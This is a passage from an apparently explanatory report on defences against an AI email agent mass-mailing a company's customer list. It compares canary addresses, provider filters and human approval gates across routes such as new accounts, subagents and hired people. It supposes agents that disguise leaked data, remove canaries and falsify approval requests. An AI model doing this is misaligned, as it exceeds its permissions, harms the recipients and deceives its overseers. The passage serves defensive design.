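The company would need 59 canaries to raise the chance to 95% for a mailing to 1,000 people. The addresses cost little and don't interfere with the agent's work, but someone has to check their inboxes and spam folders. The company also has to leave the addresses out of its own newsletters or ignore the messages it expects.

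Unlike most of the sending counters, canaries can detect mailings by hired people or outside services, as long as the messages arrive. A message to a canary shows that someone used the list, but not how many other people received it or whether an agent was responsible. Putting different canaries in each copy of the list would at least identify which copy was used.

The main weakness is that the alarm comes after a message has gone out, which would be too late for a campaign that takes 24 minutes. It would be much more useful against a scheduled job that emails 500 people a night, because the company would have a 93% chance of an alarm within five nights, before the job emailed the remaining 17,500 people.

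Agents can also disguise planted data. In tests described in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a check for encoded copies of a secret string found it in five leaks, and decoding revealed it in three more. A canary address is harder to disguise because the sender needs the real address to deliver a message. But an agent could recognise and remove canaries with no orders or past correspondence, so each canary should look like an ordinary customer.

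### What recipients' providers can do

Once a message leaves through an outside service, the recipient's mailbox provider may be the only company that can stop it. Its checks on volume, reputation and complaints work best against a new domain that sends thousands of messages at once. They are much less reliable against a marketing account with years of good history, a notification from a trusted company or 500 people using their own accounts.

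Providers can also block a web address that appears in many messages, as AkiraBot's investigators suggested. But if that address were on the small company's main website, the filter might also block the company's invoices.

Each mailbox provider sees only part of a mailing. If the 20,000 recipients were spread evenly across ten providers, each would receive 2,000 messages, well below the 5,000 at which Google and Microsoft apply their rules for bulk senders. Mailbox providers also can't stop Slack posts or text messages.

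### Which defence closes which route

The table assumes the operator's software checks all the agent's tools, including any scripts it runs. "Yes" means the defence can stop the route, and "partly" means whether it can depends on the set-up described above. Canaries only detect a mailing.

| Route | Listed destinations | Withholding | Data tracking | Shared count | Shrinking permissions | Canaries |
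|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mailing service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Detect |
| Existing marketing account | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Detect |
| Webhooks, rules and notifications | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | If the list is used |
| New email accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Detect |
| Subagents and the company's other agents | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Detect |
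| Strangers' agents | Partly | No | No | No | No | If the list is used |
| Hired people | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Detect |
| Published articles | Partly | Partly | No | Subscribers only | No | No |

Listing permitted destinations and withholding resources cover the most routes, but also take away the most freedom from the agent. Strangers' agents and published articles remain the hardest routes to control, because the message can spread without using the company's list, money or accounts. These routes also give the agent the least control over who receives the message.

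### What a person should approve

An email agent rarely needs to export a customer list, spend money or open an account, so requiring a person's approval for these actions would interrupt little ordinary work. The requirement would also block the usual way for an agent to start using a new mailing service, create a set of email accounts or hire workers. Refusing one list export could protect 20,000 people before any of them received a message.

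A request for approval should state how many records the agent is requesting, where they would go and what it would cost. Software outside the agent should supply this information, because an evasive agent could falsify it. Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to one exact call, so an agent can't use permission for one export to make another. SEAgent's prompt includes an option to "always allow this pattern", so one careless click could let an agent keep using a route around the restrictions. AESP sends every request to the human in charge, so a parent agent can't approve its own subagent's plan.

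Approvals become less useful as they become more frequent. Kravchenko and colleagues name approval fatigue as a drawback. Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who could always tell a safe request from a dangerous one, and their average was 1.84 approvals per completed task. At that rate, an agent that finished 50 tasks a day would ask for approval 92 times. A person who sees two or three requests a week has more time to ask why a support agent needs the entire customer list.

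To protect an existing marketing account, the company would also need to require approval for starting a campaign.
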